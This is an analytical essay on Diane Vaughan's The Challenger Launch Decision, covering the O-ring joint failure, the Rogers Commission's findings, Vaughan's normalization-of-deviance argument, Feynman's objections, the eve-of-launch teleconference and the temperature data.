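# Diane Vaughan's The Challenger Launch Decision: argument, evidence and reception

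## The Challenger accident, the official explanation and Vaughan's sources

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996; enlarged edition 2016), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 after engineers had advised against it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died, including Christa McAuliffe, a New Hampshire teacher who was to give lessons from orbit. A presidential commission led by former Attorney General William Rogers reported on the accident in June 1986. The press concluded from the report that managers had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. Vaughan believed this at first, but in the book she argues that the managers had followed the rules, and that over several years they and the engineers had come to accept damage to the shuttle's booster seals as normal.

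### How the joint failed

Two solid rocket boosters lifted the shuttle for the first two minutes of flight. Morton Thiokol, a contractor with a plant in Utah, made their motors. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, supervised Thiokol and was responsible for the shuttle's whole propulsion system. Workers at the launch site in Florida stacked four segments to make each motor. At each joint, the rim of the upper segment (the tang) slid into a channel in the top of the lower one (the clevis). Two O-rings, rubber-like rings about 0.28 inches thick that ran around the booster, sealed the gap between the tang and clevis. The secondary ring was a backup for the primary.

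According to the Presidential Commission, the joint's seal depended on timing. Putty inside the joint kept burning gas off the O-rings. At ignition, pressure in the motor was supposed to push the putty forward, compressing the air ahead of it and forcing the primary ring into the gap. This had to happen quickly because the same pressure bent the joint and widened the gap by as much as 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary. The gap opened fastest 200 to 300 milliseconds after ignition and finished opening by 600 milliseconds. If the ring seated late, hot gas could get past it (blow-by) and burn part of it away (erosion).

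Cold made the O-ring slower to seal the joint, because a compressed ring returns to its shape five times as readily at 75°F as at 30°F. The air at launch was at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the Commission estimated the coldest point on the failed joint at about 28°F. Earlier flights had also slightly enlarged the segments, and the average gap between tang and clevis was probably 0.004 inches, narrow enough to squash the ring against all three walls of its groove and stop gas from getting behind it to push it into place. In small-scale tests with a gap of that size, the rings failed to seal at 25°F and sealed consistently without blow-by only at 55°F. The Commission warned that its test rigs did not faithfully reproduce the real joint, but the flight record also linked cold to damage. Every launch below 61°F had left signs of heat damage on at least one ring, compared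 with four of the 21 warmer launches.

Cameras recorded puffs of smoke from the lowest of these joints on the right booster, beginning 0.678 seconds after ignition. The puffs stopped within two seconds, perhaps because combustion debris plugged the leak. At about 58 seconds a flame appeared in the same place. It breached the External Tank, which held the main engines' fuel, and the vehicle broke apart. The Commission blamed a "faulty design unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors" and named six, including temperature. Vaughan accepts this account of the hardware but disputes the account of the people involved.

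### The Commission's explanation

The inquiry began amicably. When hearings opened on 6 February 1986, a Marshall manager testified that there had been a telephone conference about the cold and that Thiokol had recommended launching. Three days later the *New York Times* published internal NASA warnings about the seals. In the closed sessions that followed, the commissioners learned that Thiokol had at first recommended against the launch, a fact NASA's top officials had left out. According to Vaughan, this was when the Commission went from cooperating with NASA to confronting it. The Commission asked NASA to keep everyone involved in the launch decision out of the agency's internal investigation.

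The Presidential Commission then assembled a strong case. Since December 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. Engineers doubted that the secondary ring would hold once the joint had bent. In July 1985, after a secondary ring had eroded on an earlier flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal flag on a serious safety problem, but then waived it for six launches in a row.

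NASA examined the engineering risks of each launch in a four-level Flight Readiness Review, which ran from the contractor (Level IV) through Marshall's project managers (Level III) and the program manager in Houston (Level II) to headquarters (Level I). The officials at Levels I and II did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and the several inches of review paperwork for Challenger did not mention the O-ring problem. Nobody told those officials that Thiokol's engineers had spent the evening before the launch arguing for delay. The Commission saw a "propensity" at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of reporting them to higher levels. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its advice, against the views of its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The report has a chapter entitled "Pressures on the System", and its history of the joint describes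 managers who failed to recognize the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally flew with it as an acceptable risk.

The Commission did not say that managers had knowingly gambled with lives, although it is reputed to have done so. It granted that NASA had followed the review process "in a procedural sense", and that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers appeared to think the erosion risk critical. It criticised the lack of a system requiring all levels of management to consider waivers, rather than the violation of an existing rule.

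Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, told the Commission that program requirements obliged Marshall to report critical problems, and that headquarters and Marshall had reviewed the seals in the summer of 1985 without involving his office, bypassing the documented reporting channels. Mulloy replied that the dispute on the eve of launch was a Level III issue that had already been resolved, violated no launch criterion and required no waiver.

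Together, pressure, apparent violations and silence towards superiors suggested a familiar culprit, which Vaughan (2004) calls the amorally calculating manager in *Theorizing disaster*, an article retracing how she reached her conclusions. The term comes from work on corporate crime. Her earlier article *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) credits it to Kagan and Scholz (1984). In this model, managers weigh costs and benefits as everyone does, but their calculation becomes amoral when self-interest, economics or politics distorts it so that intentional wrongdoing or harm results. Scholars devised the model for profit-seeking companies but also apply it to other organizations. NASA made no profit, but it had to compete for federal funding and had promised Congress and the White House an efficient shuttle.

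### From misconduct to mistake

Vaughan already had a theory of organizational misconduct when she began studying Challenger. In *Controlling Unlawful Organizational Behavior* (1983), she had examined a computer crime involving half a million dollars of Medicaid money, which the offending company believed it was owed. She argued that competition and scarcity press organizations to break rules, their structure gives them opportunities to do so, and regulators fail to deter them. Together, these conditions lead individuals to break the law on the organization's behalf.

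By 1986 Vaughan was comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence for a new book, and wanted a case from a large organization that was not a business. Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, reported from an interview with her that she had also accepted an invitation in December 1985 to give a paper on secrecy in organizations the following summer. Challenger was lost a month after she accepted. She gave the paper in Chicago in August 1986 under the title "Structural Secrecy, Organizational Misconduct", which shows that she expected to find misconduct.

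Vaughan defined misconduct as requiring rule violations, so she checked the three most controversial violations in the Commission's report against NASA's procedural documents. In the 13th month of the project, during a research year at Oxford, she found that all three actions had complied with the rules, so she discarded her hypothesis and started over.

The Commission's response to the waived launch constraint illustrates the kind of error Vaughan thought it had made. Videotapes of the hearings show commissioners angry that Mulloy had "waived" a constraint, which they took to mean that he had ignored it. In NASA's procedures, a waiver was a signed and recorded document that allowed an exception after an extra review based on engineering analysis. On that reading, the six waivers are evidence that Mulloy followed procedure.

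Vaughan's correction does not overturn the Commission's finding that the waivers came at the expense of flight safety. She says that a constraint existed to secure an extra review, not to stop flights, yet she also describes it as a status for problems serious enough to justify a decision not to launch. A manager who grants six exceptions in a row for a fault that nobody has repaired may follow the letter of such a rule while defeating its purpose. Her discovery does remove the inference from rule-breaking to deliberate wrongdoing, on which her own hypothesis had depended.

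It also changed Vaughan's question. If insiders had regarded these actions as proper at the time, the events of one night in January 1986 could not explain them, so she began to reconstruct every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. The short paper she had planned became a 575-page book, published for the tenth anniversary of the accident.

### Sources and method

Vaughan calls her method historical ethnography. Ethnographers usually learn how a group thinks by spending time with it, but Vaughan tried to reconstruct the structure and culture of a past group from documents it had produced before the event, using interviews to support and correct her reading. NASA suited this method because it wrote so much down, and because the Commission had demanded every document about the boosters and then deposited them in the National Archives.

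Vaughan gave figures for these sources in her 2004 article. The archive held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. Two volumes of the Commission's report contained 2,500 pages of hearing transcripts (in 1996 she had put the hearings at about 5,000 pages). A later investigation by a House of Representatives committee added two more volumes of hearings. Government investigators working for the Commission had conducted 160 interviews, totaling about 9,000 pages, and nearly 60 percent of the interviewees never testified in the hearings. Through the Freedom of Information Act, Vaughan obtained the engineering risk assessments that NASA had used before every shuttle launch.

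Vaughan herself interviewed NASA and Thiokol staff, a member of the Commission, three of its investigators, safety regulators and others. She talked to many of them so often that she could not say how many times. She waited until 1992 to interview the five key NASA managers, each in person for four to eight hours. She thought that in 1986 they would only have repeated what was already on the public record, and she told Davies that hindsight was bound to distort what people said after such a public accident. She also wanted to understand the documents first so that she could ask questions the Commission had not.

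Vaughan began by coding the interviews by topic, as she had done in earlier research, but gave this up after a month. Sorting statements by topic broke up each person's story, and she needed to see how one decision had led to the next. She instead went through the decisions in chronological order. She identified who had taken part in each one from the signatures on the review documents, and compared what they said in 1986 with what they had written at the time. When a later document contradicted a chapter she had drafted, she rewrote the chapter.

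Vaughan bases her criticism of the Commission on this slow reading, though she believed its members had sincerely tried to find the truth. They had little time (three months according to her article, 120 days according to her book), so they divided the work. Investigators conducted the interviews, briefed the commissioners and proposed witnesses, and information lost detail and context at each step. The commissioners searched the document database by name and keyword, which brought up memos without the exchanges before and after them. Vaughan argues that they therefore misread several documents, including engineers' memos that looked like ignored warnings.

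Hindsight also skewed the choice of witnesses. The investigators knew that the launch had ended in disaster, so they looked for people who could explain a bad decision. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. It heard the case for launching only from managers, which helped create the picture of good engineers overruled by bad managers. One of the seven, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly, told the Commission that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision. The omission was serious, but it was not concealment. The Commission's own staff had collected and preserved much of the evidence that Vaughan later used against its conclusions.

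Vaughan's sources have weaknesses. The 160 government interviews took place after the accident, when the interviewees knew the outcome and had their own conduct to defend. These interviews are just as subject to the distortion that made her postpone her own. She could check recollections of the years up to 1985 against documents written at the time, but for the teleconference she relied largely on the memories of the 34 participants, apart from the charts and final recommendation that Thiokol faxed. Boisjoly and the NASA engineer Leon Ray, who taught her the technology over the telephone, were parties to the controversy.

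The documents have a bias as well. Signed review forms are good evidence that people took the required steps but much poorer evidence of doubts that nobody wrote down, so an archive made up largely of such forms will tend to make an organization look rule-abiding. Vaughan concedes that the available records were "certainly not all the evidence", and that anyone working from an archive has to ask what went unrecorded. She notes, as an example from her own work, that no women appeared in the engineering record and that she did not seek out women elsewhere at NASA. She had dismissed the idea that a macho culture drove the launches, since NASA delayed them so often, but she later acknowledged that interviewing those women could have clarified the question.

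Before publication, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the NASA and Thiokol people she had interviewed. Their corrections were mostly small and factual, and only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation, which he felt denied the engineers any power to act. Their agreement is some evidence that the book describes procedure accurately, since they were the experts, but it is weaker evidence on blame because the book cleared several of them of deliberate wrongdoing.

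## How NASA and Thiokol came to accept O-ring damage, 1977–1985

### The joint tests and Leon Ray's memos

Vaughan spends three chapters on the decisions about the joint before 1986. The chapters start in 1977, when Thiokol pumped water into a motor case at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor to check the strength of the steel. The steel held, but instruments at one joint showed the tang and clevis bending apart, which opened the gap between them by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol's designers had calculated that the two would bend together and squeeze the O-rings tighter. According to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol's engineers doubted that the bending apart, called "joint rotation," would cause serious trouble and scheduled no further tests of it.

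Marshall's engineers were more worried. Leon Ray set out the options for the joint in an October 1977 report, then drafted two memos that his branch chief signed. The first, in January 1978, called shims (thin metal strips that tighten the joint) "mandatory" to prevent hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The second, a year later, called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" and warned that the secondary ring could lose all contact with the metal. In February 1979 Ray took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one thought that the design pushed the ring beyond its intended use and that NASA should consider another type of seal. The Commission found no reply to either memo and presented both as warnings that NASA had not accepted.

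Vaughan reads Ray's 1977 report differently, pointing out that he called "no change" unacceptable, not the design itself. He listed changes that would make the joint acceptable and later joined the team that carried them out. By 1980 NASA had adopted larger O-rings and thicker shims, and its specialists had declared the safety factors adequate.

Vaughan's account restores the important events that followed the memo, but the distinction in wording is slight, because an engineer who says a design cannot stay as it is has judged that design unacceptable. The Commission's history of the joint quotes the "no change" phrase correctly, although its opening summary says engineers judged the design unacceptable. Ray's preferred long-term fix was to redesign the tang, and the Commission found that management never recommended redesigning the joint. Ray and Thiokol were still disputing the size of the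 gap when Challenger flew.

### The first erosion in flight

The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with 0.053 inches burned from a primary O-ring in a field joint, one of the joints that workers assembled at the launch site. This remained the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in such a joint. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings. But Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight. Thiokol blamed small holes in the putty for focusing a jet of gas on one spot of the ring.

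Recovered field joints showed no further erosion for two years. During that time, Marshall's management concluded from tests that the secondary ring no longer worked as a backup once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum operating pressure. This conclusion led to the change to Criticality 1 in December 1982. NASA's program rules required a backup for Criticality 1 parts, so officials in Houston and Washington approved a waiver in March 1983, days before the sixth flight.

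Many of the managers continued to believe that the secondary O-ring would work as a backup. Glynn Lunney, then the program manager in Houston, told the Commission he had assumed it would work unless a joint combined parts with the worst permitted dimensions. The official list of critical items did not include that exception. The belief in a working backup also appeared in later arguments for accepting damage.

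### Five steps from damage to launch

Vaughan found that NASA and Thiokol dealt with O-ring damage in a sequence of five steps, which they repeated launch after launch. The sequence ran from a signal of potential danger, through an official acknowledgement of the danger and a review of the evidence, to an official decision to accept the risk, and then to a launch. The flight known as 41-B shows how it worked:

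1. The shuttle flew on 3 February 1984. Afterwards engineers found a charred patch on a primary ring in a field joint, about an inch long and 0.03 to 0.05 inches deep. A primary ring in a nozzle joint, where the nozzle meets the motor case, had also eroded.
2. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall entered the field-joint damage in its tracking system.
3. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi).
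4. Marshall recorded that erosion might recur and that this was "not a constraint to future launches". On 30 March the top-level Flight Readiness Review approved the next flight, 41-C, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".
5. Flight 41-C launched on 6 April. It returned safely, with erosion in a nozzle joint and signs of heat on a ring in a field joint.

The margin in the third step was 0.005 inches, about 5.5 percent of the predicted maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, gave the Commission a much larger margin, a factor of about two and a half. He had divided 0.125 inches, the deepest cut at which a ring had sealed in any test, by the 0.053 inches lost in 1981. Under questioning he agreed that the flight reviews had relied on 0.090 and 0.095 inches.

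Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, complained that Thiokol had not shown an eroded ring would seal. George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster contractor, warned Mulloy that the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the similar joint on the Titan rocket. The day before 41-C flew, NASA headquarters ordered a formal review of how the joints were sealed. The review was due by the end of May 1984, but Thiokol and Marshall did not deliver the final response until August 1985, after eight more flights.

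Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, the process by which people in an organization come to treat as normal what outsiders would call a departure from safe practice. In 1981 any erosion was a departure from the design, but by April 1984 NASA and Thiokol expected erosion and had a numerical limit for it. The first decision to accept erosion set an engineering standard, and a safe flight made that standard a precedent for the next decision.

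NASA's test for leaks in the joints made O-ring damage more common. Before launch, technicians forced air into the joint to check that the rings sealed, and the air blew holes in the putty. Field joints had shown damage on only one of the first nine flights, but after Marshall raised the test pressure there to 200 psi in early 1984, damage appeared on more than half of the flights. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell both told the Commission they had known of the connection. They kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hold back the air and hide a ring that was not sealing. Attributing the erosion to the test was probably correct, and it also made the erosion look like something the engineers understood.

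### The warnings of 1985

On 24 January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Hot gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, and in one, heat reached the secondary ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described jet-black grease between the rings over more than 100 degrees of the joint's circumference.

Mulloy asked Thiokol for a summary of every incident so far. In February the company reported that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It concluded that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable". The briefing at Marshall ran to 18 pages. For the top-level review on 21 February, Marshall cut it to one chart, which gave limited exposure and redundancy as the grounds for acceptance and cited the review for 41-C. The chart omitted temperature and relied on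 a redundancy that NASA had officially stopped counting on more than two years earlier. Thiokol's bench tests that spring gave its engineers more evidence about the effects of cold, which they used on the eve of the Challenger launch.

In June, Thiokol's engineers opened a nozzle joint from a flight launched on a warm April day, at 75°F, and found worse damage. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly double the supposed maximum of 0.090 inches. The secondary ring had held, but had lost 0.032 inches. Mulloy explained to the Commission that the limit assumed that the primary ring would seal. The leak check, run at only 100 psi, had failed to reveal the fault. The remedy was to test nozzle joints at 200 psi. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints was suspect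 too. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the stronger leak check.

This damage led to the launch constraint that Mulloy waived before each remaining flight. Even if the waivers were in order, as Vaughan argues, Marshall mishandled the constraint. NASA's problem-reporting requirements obliged Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, but it apparently did not. The Commission also found no mention of this constraint or its waivers in the briefing documents for any Flight Readiness Review.

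In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he had rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986 Marshall's staff mistakenly marked the problem closed. As a result, it did not come up as an open constraint in the review for Challenger, which launched five days later. It therefore did not get the extra review that, Vaughan argues, a constraint was meant to secure.

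Vaughan thinks the Commission also misread Boisjoly's memo of 31 July 1985. Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan replies that NASA ranked the possible failure of each of the shuttle's 60,000 parts by its consequences, and that "catastrophe" was a formal category that more than 700 parts shared with the boosters. On this reading, Boisjoly was stating a known classification. She says engineers who wanted to express alarm to one another used euphemisms such as "a bad day".

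That may be true of the word, but it doesn't convincingly explain the memo. Boisjoly spelled out that he meant "loss of human life", wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, and told Lund that the accepted position of flying without fear of failure had been a mistake. He was also writing to an executive at his own company, so how NASA's managers would have understood the term has limited relevance. His request is better evidence for Vaughan, because he asked for a dedicated team to solve the problem, not a halt to flights. Lund announced a task force three weeks later. By October its members were complaining of delays, and Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, opened a report with the word "HELP!"

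### Vaughan's three concepts

Vaughan explains this history with three concepts. The production of culture describes how the engineers and managers, by repeating the five steps, came to share the belief that it was safe to fly with the damage. Her most important evidence is that the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had themselves accepted erosion in the charts and risk assessments they wrote. Those documents do not fit the Commission's account of managers ignoring engineers' warnings.

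The agreement may have been less complete at Thiokol than the charts suggest. In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins (1997) finds the book mostly persuasive but notes that Vaughan had relatively limited access to events inside the company, where concern may have been greater than it appeared. Ebeling's testimony gives this some support. He told the Commission he had come to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. He said he had voiced this view, but "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

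The culture of production explains why such compromises seemed reasonable. Congress and the White House had cut the shuttle's budget and made efficiency the measure of its success. Vaughan argues that engineers were used to such conditions because their training and employers had taught them to expect tight budgets and deadlines, respect rules and hierarchy, and settle for a design that was good enough. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 largely on cost, although its evaluators ranked the company last of four bidders on design, development and verification. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan in 1992 that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on joints, because if a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost money. "On the joints," he said, "we were just eroding O-rings."

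NASA did not always put schedule before safety. In *System Effects*, Vaughan observes that it stopped flying to repair faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. It did not stop for the O-rings because the danger was ambiguous and the vehicle seemed to tolerate the damage.

Vaughan argues that nobody intervened because of structural secrecy. The damage was widely known, but the way information reached people hid how serious it was. Some signals were mixed, because clean flights followed damaged ones and suggested that a fix had worked. Others were weak, because the cause looked unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for example, attributed the January 1985 damage to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. When damage became frequent, the signals became routine. Eight of the nine flights in 1985 left some mark of hot gas on an O-ring or its surroundings,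 and repetition made each new case less alarming.

The organization's structure also filtered out information as it moved up. At the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and it left out the doubts and contradictory data. Senior officials depended on the booster group for its analysis, so they tended to ratify its conclusions. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and could not run their own tests. The outside safety panel visited only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already called it serious.

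On 19 August 1985, however, Thiokol and Marshall gave officials at headquarters a briefing that listed every earlier case of erosion, called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joints "most critical", and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought this history detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Vaughan's theory can explain why headquarters did not act, because officials received the facts together with the booster group's judgment that they were acceptable. It explains less well why Marshall left the warning about cold off its chart in February. The chart had to be short because the review lasted ten minutes, but someone still chose to drop that warning.

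### Feynman's objection

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman attacked the reasoning behind all these decisions. Officials had noted that erosion reached only a third of an O-ring's radius, while a ring cut for a test had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. They called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the ring to a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the design did not allow for any cracking. Likewise, the O-rings were not meant to erode, so erosion showed that the design had failed and could not be used to measure its safety.

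The damage also varied from flight to flight for reasons that nobody fully understood, so nothing ruled out erosion three times deeper on the next launch. Feynman wrote that past success was no more reassuring than surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. He found the mathematical model of erosion equally weak. It relied on a curve fitted to data from a similar material, and some of the data points were twice as high as the curve. If the same uncertainty applied to the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches, erosion could reach 0.180 inches, well beyond the 0.125 inches at which a ring had sealed in tests. Blow-by also meant that a ring could fail without burning through.

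Vaughan responds that Feynman misunderstood NASA's language. He was astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but she found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. A NASA document written before the first launch explained that every component would still carry some risk after engineers had done all they could, and that they had to decide before each flight whether it was acceptable. The phrase therefore showed that they had followed the safety procedure. Vaughan writes that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced them that it was safe to fly.

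Feynman wrote that officials "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion, which is close to Vaughan's own view. Vaughan's reply is effective against a charge of knowing recklessness, but Feynman had not quite made that charge. He objected to the quality of the officials' evidence, and she answers by citing the success of later missions, the kind of evidence he had rejected.

NASA used the same procedure elsewhere, which Feynman thought made it more worrying. He had found a similar decline in standards in the main engines, where some turbine blades had cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The original rule would have allowed only half the running time that test engines had survived, but NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the point at which it had already seen cracks.

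Allinson (1998) also takes up the point in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, using the bridge example against Vaughan and arguing that the normality of "acceptable risk" at NASA did not make the risk morally acceptable. Allinson unfairly treats Vaughan's explanation as a justification, since Vaughan herself calls the history "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Meiksins objects more carefully that Vaughan, in arguing that there was no wrongdoing, too often just insists that people followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven".

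Following the review procedure did not make it sound, because reviewers compared new O-ring damage with damage they had already accepted, although the original design allowed none. Engineers could therefore apply the rules honestly at every launch and still lose sight of how far they had moved from the original standard.

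## The night before the launch and the dispute over responsibility

### The teleconference

NASA called off a launch attempt at 12:36 p.m. on 27 January 1986 because of crosswinds and planned to try again the next morning. About half an hour later Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor at Marshall, asked a Thiokol colleague whether the company was worried about the cold forecast. The question reached Utah, where Robert Ebeling called the engineers together. He told Presidential Commission investigators that they were "very adamant", because the forecast was far below any temperature in their data. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, obtained a forecast showing a low of about 22°F at dawn and 26°F at the planned launch time. He asked the plant to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, so that engineers, not program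 managers, would choose the launch temperature.

In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until at least noon the next day. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, took this as advice to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Lovingood proposed bringing in Marshall's director, William Lucas, and warning Arnold Aldrich, the Level II program manager. Reinartz told Lucas about the coming discussion but did not pass on Lovingood's proposal. He confirmed to the Commission that the decision not to take the matter to Level II had been his.

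The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 participants: 14 in Utah, 15 at Marshall and five at Kennedy. They communicated only by telephone and faxed charts, some of them handwritten.

Roger Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the O-rings' rubber and thicken the grease around it, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. Bench tests suggested that the secondary ring could seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but that its chances fell after that as the joint opened. If gas got past the primary ring late, the secondary might no longer be able to stop the leak. As evidence he cited the blow-by on the January 1985 launch at 53°F. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he could not. Someone else pointed out that a launch at 75°F in October 1985 had also had blow-by. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight's was far worse, but his only evidence for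 this was the photographs and his own inspection.

Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the boosters, for his view, and Kilminster declined to recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

Mulloy disagreed with the engineers' reading of the data. In two tests at 30°F, an O-ring had sealed under a pressure rise like the motor's, although in a test device rather than a real joint. NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and he thought Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He conceded that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, but he believed only the people at Kennedy had heard him. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering,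 said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's private discussion lasted about 30. McDonald testified that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, while Mulloy insisted that the company itself had asked for the break. In Utah, Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor cases, sketched the joint for the executives, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs again. Both men gave up when they saw they were not getting through. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

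Four executives made the decision: Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed. Mulloy later gave the Commission a smaller margin, of two and a half times, and NASA had officially stopped counting on the secondary ring as a backup in 1982.

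At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out Thiokol's new position: temperature was still a concern, but the data were inconclusive and the company recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At Kennedy, McDonald kept arguing for a delay, and the NASA managers there told him the decision was not his concern. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, which rough seas had driven off station. Mulloy was worried about losing the parachutes. He did not mention the dispute over the O-rings. At 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told Lucas, who had known of Thiokol's concern since the previous evening, that the matter was resolved.

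### What the temperature data showed

The October flight weakened Boisjoly's case because it seemed to show that blow-by could happen at any temperature. The managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. Seven flights had field-joint damage, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and these temperatures alone show no obvious trend. Nobody can tell how often damage occurred at a given temperature without also counting the undamaged flights, which the Commission's flight table includes. The table covers 23 flights and omits one other launch, whose boosters sank.

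| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 0 |
| 70–73°F | 6 | 2 |
| 75–81°F | 7 | 1 |

All four cold flights had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after looking at the results.

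The stronger leak check is another possible explanation, since all four cold flights came after Marshall had raised the test pressure in the field joints to 200 psi. But the pattern remains if one counts only the 15 flights at that pressure. Damage occurred on all four of the cold ones and on two of the 11 warmer ones. (That makes six of 15, so the Commission's statement that "over half" of these flights had field-joint damage does not match its own table.)

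Mulloy's better counterargument was that Thiokol had fired motors on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F without damaging an O-ring. However, the motors lay on their sides, and before at least some of the tests, workers had smoothed out the putty in the joints. In flight, that putty could contain holes that let hot gas reach the rings.

McDonald thought the 53°F limit was hard to defend but could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F. The motor was supposedly qualified down to 40°F, and he doubted that all of its parts were. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because such a large mass of propellant would stay warm through hours of extreme cold while the joints froze. His argument did not depend on statistics, since nobody had shown that the whole joint, including the putty,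 would seal at the forecast temperature.

In a 1989 paper, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the risk of launching in the cold. They used logistic regression, which models the log odds of damage as a straight-line function of temperature, and found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. By combining the chance of damage with the chance that damage would lead to failure, they estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent. The University of Waterloo uses the paper to teach students what can go wrong when they judge a trend from part of the data.

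These estimates depend on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call this "enormous extrapolation" the crux of the problem. No flight had shown whether the trend continued in a straight line, levelled off or worsened abruptly near freezing.

NASA or Thiokol could have identified the pattern in the table on 27 January. The Commission found that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed it, and that neither organization had done one. The 13 percent estimate was made three years later, and the tests in which cold rings failed to seal in a narrow gap were run only during the investigation. A count of damaged flights would have refuted the argument that the October flight made temperature irrelevant, but it would not have proved that the joint would fail, because every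 earlier joint had held.

Feynman's best-known contribution to the hearings was to drop a piece of O-ring into ice water. Vaughan objects that everyone on the teleconference already knew that cold hardens rubber, and that the real dispute was over milliseconds, joint movement and redundancy. Allinson replies that the demonstration was about timing, because the chilled rubber took seconds to recover its shape and the joint had only a fraction of a second to seal. This is a fair point, but gas pressure in the motor was also supposed to push the ring into place, so the demonstration could not settle the question.

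### Conformity as the cause

Vaughan assembled all the evidence about the teleconference only when she wrote the book's last chapters. She then saw that the factors she had used to explain the earlier launches also explained this one. The participants treated unprecedented cold as they had treated erosion, as one more anomaly to assess by the usual methods. She concluded that "conformity, not deviance" caused the disaster.

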